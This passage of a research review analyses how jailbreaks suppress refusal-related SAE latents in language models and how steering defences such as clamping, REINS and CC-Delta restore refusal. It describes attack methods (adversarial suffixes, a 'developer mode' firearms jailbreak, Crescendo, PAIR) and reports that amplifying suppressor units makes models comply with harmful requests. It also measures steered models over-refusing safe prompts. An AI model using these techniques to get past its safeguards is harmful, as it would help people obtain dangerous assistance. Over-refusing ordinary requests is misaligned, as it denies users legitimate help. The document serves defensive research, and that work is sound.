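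The rewritten prompts may also ask for something worse than the originals. In one published pair, the rewritten version describes data collection as illicit and unauthorised, while the original presents it as ordinary data analysis. The model may refuse one and answer the other because they ask for different things, and the latents may differ for the same reason.

Yeo and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by keeping the harmful request unchanged and adding an adversarial suffix. The suffix suppressed the refusal latents by 0.72 on Gemma and 0.35 on Llama, compared with 0.50 and 0.49 for reversing the harm latents. In an example from Gemma, reversing the harm latents had much less effect once the suffix had suppressed the refusal latents. Because only the suffix changed, the experiment is causal evidence that suffixes lower refusal latents, but it doesn't show whether the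 lower activations make the model comply.

### Restoring what the jailbreak changed

A rescue test would address that last question. The experimenter runs the jailbroken prompt but sets the refusal latents to the values they had on the plain prompt. If $m$ is the probability of refusal, the share of the lost refusal that comes back is

$$\text{rescue} = \frac{m(x_{\text{jail}} \mid \text{do}(z = z_{\text{plain}})) - m(x_{\text{jail}})}{m(x_{\text{plain}}) - m(x_{\text{jail}})}$$

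Suppose the model refuses the plain prompt with probability 0.95 and the jailbroken one with probability 0.10. If restoring the latents raises refusal on the jailbroken prompt to 0.70, the rescue is $0.60 / 0.85$, or about 0.71, which would suggest that the jailbreak worked largely by lowering those latents. If refusal rises only to 0.12, lowering them probably had little to do with the model's compliance.

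A rescue test needs to restore the latents to their values on the plain prompt, because a strong enough clamp can make a model refuse even a harmless request. Defences that steer latents upward during a jailbreak therefore count as rescue tests only if they restore those values.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, come closest to this test. They start with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version of it that the model answers. They then replace part of the jailbreak's activation with the corresponding part from the plain request, along one SAE decoder direction $d$ (scaled to length one) and at one token:

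$$h' = h_{\text{jail}} - (d \cdot h_{\text{jail}})\,d + (d \cdot h_{\text{plain}})\,d$$

With $h_{\text{jail}} = (1, 5)$, $h_{\text{plain}} = (4, 2)$ and $d = (1, 0)$, the result is $(4, 5)$. Each replacement is called a patch. The two prompts usually differ in length, so Kumar and Ahuja repeat or skip tokens of the plain request until the lengths match.

Their method, LOCA, uses gradients to estimate which patch would bring the model's predictions for the first word closest to those on the plain request. It applies that patch, recalculates the estimates and chooses the next one, up to 20 patches. It recalculates because one patch can change the effect of another. A version that chose all its patches in advance did worse in a comparison on Gemma 2 2B.

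The jailbreaks came from a collection of 10,800 attacks produced by 35 methods. Kumar and Ahuja kept those that succeeded on a model that had refused the plain request.

| Model | Eligible jailbreaks | Average patches to restore refusal | Depth at which this worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 225 | 6 to 8 | Early layers |
| Gemma 2 2B | 334 | 12 | Before the middle |
| Qwen 3 8B | 222 | 10 | Past the middle |
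| Gemma 3 27B | 438, of which they tested 140 | 9 | Past the middle |

On Llama, LOCA restored refusal in every case from an early layer onwards. Kumar and Ahuja also adapted the selection methods of Yeo and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues, but these usually failed to restore refusal even after 20 patches. This is a partial control, because it shows that changing 20 parts of the activation is not enough unless they are the right ones.

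These results use a narrow test for refusal, which is whether the first token matches that of the original refusal. In 10% of the Llama pairs and 5.5% of the Gemma 2 pairs, the reply to the successful jailbreak began with the same word as the refusal. As a check, Kumar and Ahuja ran the HarmBench classifier on full replies to 50 Llama jailbreaks after all 20 patches. LOCA left fewer harmful answers than the other two methods, though the classifier does not distinguish a refusal from broken text.

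LOCA shows that a few changes to natural values can bring refusal back, but it doesn't directly test the refusal latents. It searches the whole SAE dictionary for directions that restore the first word, which may not belong to latents that the jailbreak silenced. Each patch also replaces everything along a direction, including contributions from other latents and from the reconstruction error. Surprisingly, matching the instruction tokens at random worked about as well as matching them in order. The patches may therefore restore a general signal that the request is harmful rather than undo the specific changes that the jailbreak made.

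In one of Kumar and Ahuja's examples, a jailbreak tells Llama it is in a special developer mode and asks how to acquire firearms illegally. Two patches in a middle layer restored refusal. One increased activity along the direction of a latent that fires after harmful requests, and the other reduced activity along the direction of a latent that fires after requests for computer code. If this explanation is right, the jailbreak both weakened a sign of harm and added a sign of harmlessness. At an earlier layer, restoring refusal took five patches, most of which reduced signals associated with harmless or generic text. The last patch increased a latent that fires on harmless questions, and they could not explain this result.

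Lindsey and colleagues ran a smaller rescue test on the letter puzzle. When they activated a unit representing bomb-making just after Haiku had written the word, harmful-request units became active and Haiku could refuse immediately. Activating more general units for "bomb" never raised the probability of refusal above 6%. This supports their view that the missing signal was specifically about making a bomb. But the test covers a single case, and they set the unit to ten times the activation it reached later in the same reply.

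Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, report that a vector they extracted from one class of jailbreaks also made other classes less effective. This suggests that different jailbreaks share part of their mechanism, but a single vector doesn't show which latents are involved.

### Producing the fall without the jailbreak

The opposite of a rescue test is to lower the latents on a plain prompt and see whether the model complies. Swain and Dutta (2026) did something close to this in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, using transcoder units in five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They focus on suppressors, which are active units that lower a safety-related unit's input. A suppressor's influence per unit of activation is $d_s \cdot u_f$, which is negative, where $d_s$ is the suppressor's decoder direction and $u_f$ is the vector the safety unit's encoder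 uses to read the residual stream.

Suppose the rest of the residual stream contributes 3 to the safety unit's input, and a suppressor with an influence of −0.5 has an activation of 4. The input is then $3 - 2 = 1$, and the safety unit can be active. If a jailbreak doubles the suppressor's activation to 8, the input falls to −1 and the safety unit's activation is zero.

Swain and Dutta used an automated attack to rewrite refused prompts until they succeeded as jailbreaks. For the units that ranked highest on their measure, suppression rose two- to fourfold and activation fell by up to 80%. In their tests, zeroing a single unit turned up to 82.5% of refusals into compliance. This is surprising, given that Prakash and colleagues found latents that became active when others were removed. But the figure is for the most effective unit and covers only prompts on which it was active, so it doesn't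 rule out backups elsewhere.

They then amplified the suppressors on refused prompts without changing the wording. The safety units' activations fell and the models complied more often with related harmful requests, while amplifying random units had no such effect. This is stronger evidence than the correlation in jailbreaks, because the activations fell without a jailbreak. But the suppressors may also affect compliance in other ways. For example, a unit that represents fiction might suppress a safety unit and also directly make the model more likely to write a story. Holding the safety unit's activation fixed while amplifying its suppressors would separate these effects.

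## What happens when a refusal latent is turned up?

Clamping a refusal latent to a high value makes a model refuse more often. In the main test, by O'Brien and colleagues, the steered model refused almost every unsafe prompt in one benchmark. It also refused most of the safe ones and lost about half of its accuracy on tests of knowledge and mathematics, even though it refused none of the questions in those tests. A high enough activation is therefore sufficient for refusal, but these side effects make it harder to tell what the latent does in the unmodified model.

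### Choosing the latent

The researchers had found 52 candidate latents in one of Phi-3 Mini's refusals. They clamped each one to 12 at the model's sixth layer, ran the model on 250 random WildGuard prompts and counted the refusals. The table shows the two latents that raised refusal of unsafe prompts the most, and one that makes the model talk about philosophy.

| Latent clamped to 12 | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
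|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 5.8% |
| Top latent | 97% | 65% |
| Runner-up | 84% | 18% |
| Philosophy latent | 34% | 30% |

O'Brien and colleagues used the top latent for their main experiments because it had the strongest effect on unsafe prompts. However, the second-ranked latent was more selective. It widened the gap in refusal rates between unsafe and safe prompts from 52 points to 66, while the top latent narrowed it to 32. Some of the over-refusal in their main results therefore comes from the choice of latent.

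The 250 prompts came from the same test set as the main WildGuard results, which may make those results look slightly better than they should. But the effect is much too large for the shared test set to explain.

### What the model gained and lost

The next table gives the results on the full benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The multi-turn row shows how often an automated attack got the model to comply, so lower is better there.

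| | No clamp | Top latent at 10 | Top latent at 12 | Runner-up at 12 | Both at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.33% | 90.65% | 96.02% | 79.10% | 98.81% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | 90.50% | 92.00% | 94.00% | 94.00% | 96.50% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.92% | 42.74% | 32.58% | – | – |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.03% | 40.63% | 68.36% | 19.47% | 90.26% |
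| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.60% | 36.40% | 45.60% | 34.40% | 69.60% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.80% | 58.62% | 35.98% | 57.51% | 25.97% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.00% | 60.11% | 53.82% | 55.21% | 53.18% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.50% | 69.98% | 35.56% | 76.88% | 8.34% |

At a clamp of 10, refusal rose by 32 points on unsafe WildGuard prompts and by 35 on safe ones. Raising the clamp to 12 added only 5 more points of refusal on unsafe prompts, but it added 28 on safe prompts and lowered GSM8K accuracy by 34 points. Clamping both latents reduced the MMLU score to about the level of random guessing among four options.

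In the multi-turn attack, called Crescendo, GPT-4o starts with innocent questions, moves towards a harmful goal over at most ten turns, and backtracks when the model refuses. O'Brien and colleagues ran about 100 conversations for each of five goals and counted a success if the model complied at any turn. With the latent clamped at 12, the success rate fell from 80% to 40% for malware instructions and from 88% to 45% for instructions on making a Molotov cocktail. For vaccine misinformation, which seldom succeeded even without clamping, it fell from 22% to 17%. With the latent clamped at 10, the success rate for one goal (blaming the gender pay gap on women's choices) rose by 4 points, but a change that small could be due to chance in samples of this size.

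A 2025 revision of the paper added two other attacks, with very different results. Low clamp values were enough against optimised suffixes. Clamping both latents to 4 cut the success rate of suffixes optimised on Phi-3 Mini from 54% to 13%, and clamping them to 6 cut it to 3%. Clamping to 6 also lowered MMLU by 7 points and GSM8K by less than 1 point. The researchers had predicted the drop in attack success because they theorised that such suffixes work by suppressing refusal latents, which a clamp would keep active.

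That would make the experiment a loose version of the rescue test. But they optimised the suffixes against the model without the clamp, and a suffix tuned so closely to one model might stop working after almost any change to the model's activations. They didn't report what happens when an unrelated latent is clamped instead of the refusal latents.

The other attack, PAIR, uses a language model to keep rewriting the request in response to the target's replies, so it can adapt to a steered model. Clamping the top latent to 6 lowered the attack's success rate only from 91% to 82%. Lowering it to 10% required a clamp of 12, at which the model loses much of its general ability. The two experiments clamped different numbers of latents, but the contrast suggests that clamping worked against the suffix attack partly because that attack was fixed in advance.

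### Why refusals don't explain the lost accuracy

O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the steered model's test scores fell because it refused some of the questions, and found no refusals in any of the three benchmarks. The model gave wrong answers instead. In one published example, it was asked how many flats are empty in a building that has 15 floors of 8 flats and is three-quarters full. It answered 270, which is more flats than the building has.

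The losses also weren't concentrated in topics that might provoke a refusal. Accuracy fell in every MMLU subject. The three largest drops were in high-school history, where questions about wars and atrocities might look sensitive, but marketing came next, falling from 89% to 41%. Mostly, accuracy fell further in subjects where it had started higher. College mathematics lost the least, 5 points, but it had started at 35%, only 10 points above chance.

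On MMLU, the steered model also came to favour answer C, although the correct answers are spread fairly evenly over the four letters. Some arithmetic gives a sense of scale. If the model had picked C blindly on a share $s$ of the questions and kept its usual accuracy on the rest, its score would be

$$0.25\,s + 0.688\,(1 - s)$$

This equals the observed 0.36 when $s$ is about 0.75. The real pattern is surely messier, but the clamp evidently disturbed how the model chooses an answer, and the letter C has nothing to do with safety.

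No one knows why the clamp does this. O'Brien and colleagues offer no mechanism, and in a 2025 workshop poster they call the effect "catastrophic degradation". The size of the change is a plausible cause. Their SAE has decoder directions of length one, so clamping an inactive latent to 12 adds a vector of length 12 to the residual stream. This changes the input to every later layer, whether or not the prompt has anything to do with refusing.

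### The philosophy latent as a control

O'Brien and colleagues amplified the philosophy latent to test whether the damage was specific to refusal. When asked for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, the model attributed the turtles to "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing". When asked how to cancel a mobile phone subscription, it brought up Kant. It still gave the correct location of the United Nations headquarters.

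Amplifying this latent could reduce benchmark accuracy even more than amplifying the refusal latent did. The lost accuracy therefore seems to be a general risk of clamping a latent this hard, at least with this SAE and at this layer, rather than a result of making the model safer.

Clamping the philosophy latent lowered refusal of unsafe prompts from 57.5% to 34%, so not every strong disturbance produces the rise seen with the top latent. But it also raised apparent refusal of safe prompts from 6% to 30%. The classifier may have counted some replies that drifted into philosophy as refusals because they didn't answer the question. If so, some of the over-refusal under the top latent could also be off-topic replies counted as refusals. Of the other candidates, only the top latent raised refusal of safe prompts that far.

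A single latent is a weak control, especially since the researchers picked it for having an obvious effect. The result shows that an unrelated latent can do this much damage, but not that most would.

### Compared with a system prompt

A developer who wants more refusals can also ask for them in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. O'Brien and colleagues tried one that told Phi-3 Mini to be responsible, avoid harmful content and stop engaging with users who kept pressing. With that prompt and no clamp, the model refused 69.5% of unsafe WildGuard prompts, compared with 58% without the system prompt and 91% at a clamp of 10.

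On multi-turn attacks, the clamp can't be reliably compared with the system prompt because the paper reports two conflicting results for the prompt. The main results give an attack success rate of 29.36% with the system prompt, slightly better than the strongest clamp. An appendix gives 71.2% for the same prompt, which is worse than having no prompt. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge. This 42-point gap is larger than the clamp's reported 23-point drop on these attacks, from 56% to 33%. That drop may still be real if the same judge scored both conditions in the same way, but it is much weaker evidence than the single-turn results.

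They also tried making the model attend more strongly to the system prompt by adjusting up to 64 of its attention heads. With one choice of heads, the model refused 91.6% of unsafe WildGuard prompts, about the same as with the clamp at 10. General performance tended to fall as they adjusted more heads, though one selection of heads didn't change refusal or performance much. The trade-off therefore isn't unique to SAE latents.

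### The same experiment on Llama

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, again with an SAE at layer 6, and found two latents that raised refusal. These are the results for the one that did less damage:

| Clamp | Unsafe WildGuard refused | Safe WildGuard refused | Safe XSTest refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.81% | 3.07% | 8.00% | 67.95% | 78.85% |
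| 1.5 | 72.81% | 6.88% | 5.60% | 65.56% | 81.43% |
| 2.0 | 76.53% | 8.47% | 6.80% | 63.38% | 76.57% |
| 2.5 | 79.97% | 11.85% | 8.00% | 59.09% | 60.65% |
| 3.0 | 82.23% | 16.19% | 9.60% | 53.13% | 7.05% |
| 4.0 | 84.48% | 24.97% | 15.20% | 40.04% | 0.38% |

The paper's shorter summary of these results gives the wrong refusal rate for safe XSTest prompts at a clamp of 2.5. It lists 60.65%, the same as the GSM8K score at that clamp, but the full results list 8.00%, which fits the neighbouring values. The GSM8K score was therefore copied into the summary by mistake. The wrong figure would mean that Llama refused most harmless questions containing alarming words, when it actually refused no more of them than before.

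Amplifying a latent from one refusal also made Llama refuse many more unsafe prompts. At a clamp of 1.5, refusal of unsafe prompts rose by 13 points, over-refusal on WildGuard rose by 4 points, and GSM8K accuracy didn't fall. At 3.0, the model could barely do grade-school mathematics but still answered 84% of the safe WildGuard prompts. Over-refusal and lost accuracy rose together on Phi-3 Mini, but the Llama results suggest that they are separate effects.

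Refusal rates at the highest clamp values mean very little. With the other Llama latent, the model refused 57% of safe WildGuard prompts at a clamp of 6 but 0.11% at a clamp of 8. By then its MMLU accuracy had fallen below 4%, far worse than guessing, which suggests that it was no longer giving valid answers.

Phi models may also be unusually fragile. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) compared several models and found that the refusal direction was most entangled with general ability in Phi-4-Mini, a later relative of Phi-3 Mini. But the problem is not confined to Phi models, since Llama's performance in mathematics also collapsed. Applying the clamp only to prompts that look unsafe avoids much of the damage but doesn't explain why it occurs.

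### Control of the decision, or a general push?

If amplifying the latent made the model better at recognising harm, refusal should rise mainly on unsafe prompts. If it made the model readier to refuse anything, refusal should rise on both kinds, and most on prompts that the model was already close to refusing. A simple way to model such a general push is to suppose that the clamp multiplies the odds of refusal by the same factor $k$ for safe and unsafe prompts:

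$$\frac{p'}{1 - p'} = k\,\frac{p}{1 - p}$$

Here $p$ is the refusal rate without the clamp and $p'$ the rate with it. At a clamp of 10, the refusal rate on unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 58.33% to 90.65%. The odds of refusal rose from 1.4 to 9.7, so $k$ is about 6.9. If the clamp multiplied the odds for safe prompts by the same factor, their refusal rate would rise from 6.03% to 30.8%. The table compares such predictions with the measured rates.

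| Latent and clamp | Unsafe refused | Safe refused, predicted | Safe refused, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, runner-up at 12 | 79.1% | 14.8% | 19.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini, top latent at 10 | 90.7% | 30.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3 Mini, top latent at 12 | 96.0% | 52.5% | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B at 2.0 | 76.5% | 6.5% | 8.5% |

In all four cases, including the runner-up that had seemed selective, refusal of safe prompts rose somewhat more than a uniform push would predict. The runner-up's gap between refusal rates for safe and unsafe prompts widened because unsafe prompts started near the middle of the scale, where the same push changes a percentage most. The uniform-push model is crude, but these results don't suggest that amplification sharpened the distinction between safe and unsafe requests.

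Joad and colleagues reached a similar view after steering Gemma 2 9B and a Llama model with the averaged decoder directions of ten refusal latents. They built a test set on which the unmodified model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. With latents chosen on WildGuard, Gemma refused 66%, 89% and then 100% of the harmful prompts as they increased the strength, and 49%, 70% and 100% of the harmless ones. They describe this as a single control knob, which fits the strongest setting. At the weaker settings, though, Gemma refused harmful prompts clearly more often than harmless ones, so a prompt's harmfulness still affected refusal. Llama sometimes showed the reverse. With latents chosen on requests for help with crimes, it refused 98% of the harmless prompts and only 59% of the harmful ones at the strongest setting.

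A latent may have a real role in refusal even if turning it up produces refusals whatever the prompt says. That should happen if the latent acts after the model has assessed the harm. But a vector with no part in ordinary refusals could do the same, for instance by promoting the words that refusals begin with. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a case like this in a small model that declines questions instead of answering them wrongly. Several latents make up the refusal direction there, but only one produces the opening word, and the causal effect comes through that word.

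The wording of steered refusals also suggests that steering makes the model more likely to refuse in general. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma on harmful prompts along a direction derived from requests that treat the model as a person. Every resulting refusal cited the model's limitations as a program, and none objected to the harm. With a direction derived from incomplete requests, 76% of the refusals described the request as unclear. Both directions came from average activations rather than single latents, and the pattern was weaker on Llama. Still, the results show that a vector can stop a model from answering a harmful request without making it treat the request as harmful.

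*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) counts a direction as controlling a behaviour only if adding it induces the behaviour and removing it suppresses the behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues amplified their latents but did not ablate them, so they tested only the first condition. The steering dimensionality paper also found that several distinct directions control safety refusals about equally well, so success with one doesn't show that it is the one the model normally uses.

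Another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues suggests how far the clamp moves the latent from its usual values. They multiplied the top latent's own value on each prompt instead of fixing it at a constant, and did so before the step that keeps only the 32 largest values. The smallest factor they report, 100, raised refusal of safe XSTest prompts from 21.6% to 32.8%, less than clamping to 10 did, and left the benchmark scores almost unchanged. If the two interventions work in roughly the same way, the latent's usual value on these prompts is about 0.1 or lower, and a clamp of 10 is around a hundred times that.

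Larger factors did more harm than good. Multiplying the latent by 500 raised refusal of safe XSTest prompts to 74% but barely changed refusal of unsafe ones, which was already high. MMLU accuracy fell to 1.8%. Multiplying zero has no effect, so the latent must have been slightly active on ordinary exam questions too, which makes it hard to regard as a dedicated signal for refusing. It may reach much higher values while the model is writing a refusal, which is where O'Brien and colleagues found it, but they don't report those values as numbers. Clamping the latent to the level it reaches in the model's own refusals would better test whether its natural activity is enough to cause a refusal.

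## Can a model be steered to refuse without side effects?

Steering can make a model refuse many more harmful requests with little effect on harmless ones, but the best results so far depend on a separate check that turns steering on only when a prompt looks harmful. When steering is always on, the model refuses some harmless requests, follows instructions less well or writes worse text. Researchers have also tried to reduce these side effects by choosing latents better, fitting the steering to protect other behaviour, and predicting which latents will cause them.

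### Blocking the harmful answer and producing a refusal

O'Brien and colleagues only amplified refusal latents. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *REINS* that this can leave whatever drives the harmful answer active. Their method uses one set of latents to weaken the harmful answer and another to produce a refusal.

The first set is different for each prompt. The unmodified model begins an answer of up to 32 tokens, which the user never sees. Attribution then picks out the latents that most support that opening, and the method sets them to zero while the model writes its real reply. The second set is the same for every prompt. To find it, Ding and colleagues ran the model on 16 examples of refusals and scored each latent $j$ by

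$$\Delta_j = \mu_j^{\text{refusal}} - \max(\mu_j^{\text{neutral}},\ \mu_j^{\text{harmful}})$$

where each $\mu_j$ is the latent's mean activation on refusals, ordinary answers or harmful answers. A latent that averages 3 on refusals and 2.8 on ordinary answers scores at most 0.2, since it probably reflects the general style of an assistant. One that averages 3 on refusals and no more than 0.5 on the others scores at least 2.5. The method raises the best latents in proportion to their scores, but only on the first few tokens of the reply. On the larger of the two main models, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, it raised just two.

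The test prompts come from GUISE, a set of 900 harmful requests with cover stories such as a screenplay or a security exercise. Each has a matched safe request in the same setting. Ding and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from Qwen3.5-4B-Base, so the high rate of harmful answers without steering partly reflects how they built the set. They used 600 of the prompts to choose latents and settings, and the other 300 for the results below.

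| Intervention on Qwen3.5-4B-Base | Harmful answer | Coherent refusal | Other safe reply | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Random latents zeroed | 90.4% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Refusal-SAE | 65.0% | 2.3% | 13.7% | 19.0% |
| CorrSteer-A | 43.7% | 23.7% | 12.3% | 20.3% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 7.3% | 2.7% |

Most of the fall in harmful answers under REINS came from real refusals. Two other language models that judged the same replies also put the refusal rate between 61% and 63%. Collapse needs its own column because it can also lower the rate of harmful answers. CorrSteer-A steers with latents whose activity correlates with the model's own refusals. On another benchmark, AdvBench, it cut harmful answers from 49.1% to zero, but every reply had collapsed.

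The Refusal-SAE row reports a baseline that Ding and colleagues named after O'Brien and colleagues' paper, but the method is different. The baseline suppresses latents that are more active on harmful prompts than on safe ones, whereas O'Brien and colleagues amplified refusal latents. Many of the suppressed latents may be harm latents, which can help trigger refusal, so suppressing them could make the model more compliant. On AdvBench, harmful answers rose from 49.1% to 66.5% under this baseline.

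Ding and colleagues also tested the two parts of REINS separately. Suppressing the latents behind the harmful answer reduced harmful answers, but many replies became harmless text without a refusal. Boosting the refusal latents produced more refusals but left many harmful answers. A drop in harmful answers is therefore not enough to show that an intervention has strengthened refusal.

The two sets also shared almost no latents. This is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms, because the scoring rule for the first set penalised latents associated with refusal, and the rule for the second penalised latents associated with harmful content.

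Both main models are base models, which have not had the fine-tuning that normally teaches a chat model to refuse. The results show that boosting a few latents can help produce refusals in a model that rarely refuses, but they don't show that a chat model relies on the same latents. The method also worked on the smaller Qwen3.5-2B-Base, where harmful answers fell from 88.7% to 24.8% and refusals rose from 1.7% to 43.9%, though 12.8% of replies collapsed. Gemma 3 1B, the only chat model tested, improved much less. Its harmful answers fell from 82.0% to 51.7% and its refusals rose from 3.0% to 21.3%. Fine-tuning may not be the reason, because Gemma is also the smallest of the three models and comes from a different family.

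### What a gate fixes

REINS has large side effects when it is always on. Ding and colleagues therefore added a gate that turns steering on or off based on the prompt. The table compares the two versions on Qwen3.5-4B-Base.

| Measure | No steering | Always on | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam answers that changed | 0% | 26.4% | 0.1% |
| MMLU-Pro accuracy | 50.0% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| GPQA accuracy | 40.0% | 35.1% | 40.0% |
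| MT-Bench conversation score | 7.25 | 3.15 | 7.22 |
| Instruction-following (IFEval, strict) | 41.7% | 21.4% | 41.4% |
| Matched safe prompts refused | 3.7% | 22.3% | 4.7% |
| Harmful prompts refused | 3.7% | 63.7% | 62.7% |

The first row shows what Ding and colleagues call the collateral effect (CE, which in other papers usually means cross-entropy). It counts every multiple-choice answer that differs from the unmodified model's, including changes from one wrong answer to another, so it can be much larger than the loss of accuracy. They measured it by applying the latents chosen for each harmful prompt to the same 100 exam questions. In ordinary use, the method would choose its first set of latents separately for each question, so the damage might be different.

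The multiple-choice scores make the side effects of always-on steering look milder than they are. Ding and colleagues describe "some reduction" in open-ended ability, but the conversation score fell by more than half.

The gate averages the latents' activations over the prompt's tokens into a vector $v(x)$. It compares this with a vector $w$, which holds the largest differences between the average harmful prompt and the average harmless one:

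$$s(x) = \frac{v(x) \cdot w}{\lVert v(x) \rVert\,\lVert w \rVert}$$

Steering turns on when $s(x)$ reaches a threshold, which happened on 99.3% of the harmful test prompts and 3.5% of the harmless ones.

Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the improvement. If a share $q$ of harmless prompts opens the gate, and steering adds damage $D$ when it is on, the damage that remains is roughly

$$D_{\text{gated}} \approx q\,D$$

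The gate opened on 4.33% of the matched safe prompts. Always-on steering increased over-refusal on these prompts by 18.7 percentage points, so multiplying the two predicts an increase of 0.8 points with the gate. The measured increase was 1.0 point. The gate reduces side effects because most harmless prompts are no longer steered, but it does not make the latents more specific to refusal. When the gate opens by mistake, the steering has the same side effects as before.

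With a gate this accurate, a developer might not need steering. A program that returned a fixed refusal whenever the gate opened would have refused 99.3% of the harmful test prompts, compared with 62.7% for gated steering. It would also have refused about 4% of the matched safe prompts. Steering could still be useful if the model's own refusals were more helpful than a fixed message, but Ding and colleagues didn't compare the two.

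It is unclear how well the gate would work on other disguises, because its calibration and test prompts came from the same generator. In the published examples, most harmful prompts are long requests for a script, guide or document, while most safe ones are short questions, so the gate may rely partly on the form of the prompt. It would provide no protection against a harmful prompt that failed to open it.

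### Reversing the changes that jailbreaks make

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, chose latents without needing any examples of refusals. They took a harmful request on its own and the same request inside a jailbreak template, then compared the latents on the words that the two prompts share:

$$d_j = \bar{z}_j^{\text{plain}} - \bar{z}_j^{\text{jailbreak}}$$

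Suppose a latent averages 4 on the words of the plain request but only 1 on the same words inside the jailbreak, so $d_j = 3$. If a statistical test finds a consistent shift across many pairs, the latent becomes a candidate. The defence, CC-Delta, then adds the average shift, multiplied by an adjustable strength, to the best candidates on every token except special tokens. Comparing only the shared words excludes the template's own vocabulary, but the template can still affect how the model represents the shared words.

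This resembles a rescue test because it puts back what the jailbreak removed. But it adds the same average amount on every prompt instead of restoring each prompt's own values, and the steering strength can exceed the natural difference. So success shows that the chosen latents can counteract jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that the jailbreaks worked by changing them.

Assogba and colleagues used five jailbreak templates to select latents, then tested the defence on four chat models with 12 attacks, seven of which they had held out. Their safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the replies, as rated by two automated judges. For the results in the next table, they tuned the steering to get the highest safety score without lowering any score for knowledge, instruction-following or fluency by more than 10 points. The last two columns show simpler defences. One adds a reminder to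 the prompt telling the model to behave responsibly, and the other blocks prompts that OpenAI's moderation service flags.

| Model | No defence | SAE steering | Reminder | Moderation filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 77.3 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 64.1 | 78.9 |

Steering beat the reminder on three of the four models, but the filter beat both on all four. The comparison is somewhat unfair to steering, because Assogba and colleagues took the filter's utility scores from the undefended model, which ignores any harmless prompts the filter would block. Even so, on this evidence, someone who wants a modest gain in safety with few side effects has little reason to prefer steering.

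Steering has more of an advantage against PAIR, an adaptive attack. On Llama, PAIR lowered the safety score to 17.3. The filter raised it to 36.0, while steering raised it to 32.0 under the 10-point limit and 66.7 under a 25-point limit. Under the 25-point limit, steering beat the filter on three of the four models.

The main side effect was worse instruction-following. Under the 10-point limit, it fell by 7 to 9 points, while general knowledge fell by less than 3. O'Brien and colleagues saw much larger losses in knowledge with strong clamps. Assogba and colleagues suspect that jailbreaking and following instructions are closely linked. That makes sense for their templates, which tell the model to adopt a persona or answer in a special format. Making a model less responsive to such instructions could also make it worse at following harmless ones. On OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, the model's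 willingness to answer harmless prompts declined more slowly than its instruction-following did.

The highest safety scores are misleading because they don't distinguish refusals from incoherent text. When Assogba and colleagues removed the limit on side effects, safety reached about 99 on all four models, but the text became incoherent. The fluency score was zero on Llama and Gemma 2 9B.

Careful selection of latents seems to account for much of the benefit. On Llama, dropping either the comparison of shared words or the statistical test gave a worse trade-off, and dropping both severely damaged the model's general ability. Good results often required tens to hundreds of latents, and Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier SAE steering failed partly because it used only a handful. Spreading a change over many latents also lets each one stay closer to its usual values, though they didn't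 test whether this explains the improvement.

The SAE is needed only to choose the change. Because the defence adds fixed amounts to fixed latents and keeps the reconstruction error, the whole intervention reduces to

$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_{j \in S} \bar{d}_j\, d_j^{\text{dec}}$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen latents, $\bar{d}_j$ is the average shift and $d_j^{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction. The sum is one vector, which developers can calculate in advance. This also explains why side effects remain. The model receives the same vector on harmless prompts, whether or not the latents would have been active there.

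The 25 highest-ranked latents on Llama were all less active on the jailbreaks than on the plain requests, and only six were active on the jailbreaks at all. That fits the idea that jailbreaks suppress signals the model would otherwise have. But the latents are hard to interpret as parts of refusal. The top latent's label concerns legal limits on free speech, but other labels concern musicians, health drinks and computer code.

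### Latents that work through other latents

A latent may steer a model towards refusal even if it is equally common in refusals and harmful answers. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, chooses latents by how they would change the firing rates of the whole dictionary. For a latent that fires at rate $p_A$ in one set of texts and $p_B$ in another, the difference between the sets is

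$$J = H\!\left(\frac{p_A + p_B}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_A) + H(p_B)}{2}$$

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

$J$ is 0.53 for a latent that fires on 90% of one set and 10% of the other, and zero for a latent that fires equally often on both. Morise sums $J$ over all latents and searches for a steering vector that would move the model's firing rates away from those of harmful replies and towards those of harmless ones.

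Decoder directions overlap with other latents' encoder directions, so raising one latent also changes how often others fire. The method counts these indirect changes as part of the latent's effect. It can therefore select a latent that hardly distinguishes the two sets itself but shifts many others that do.

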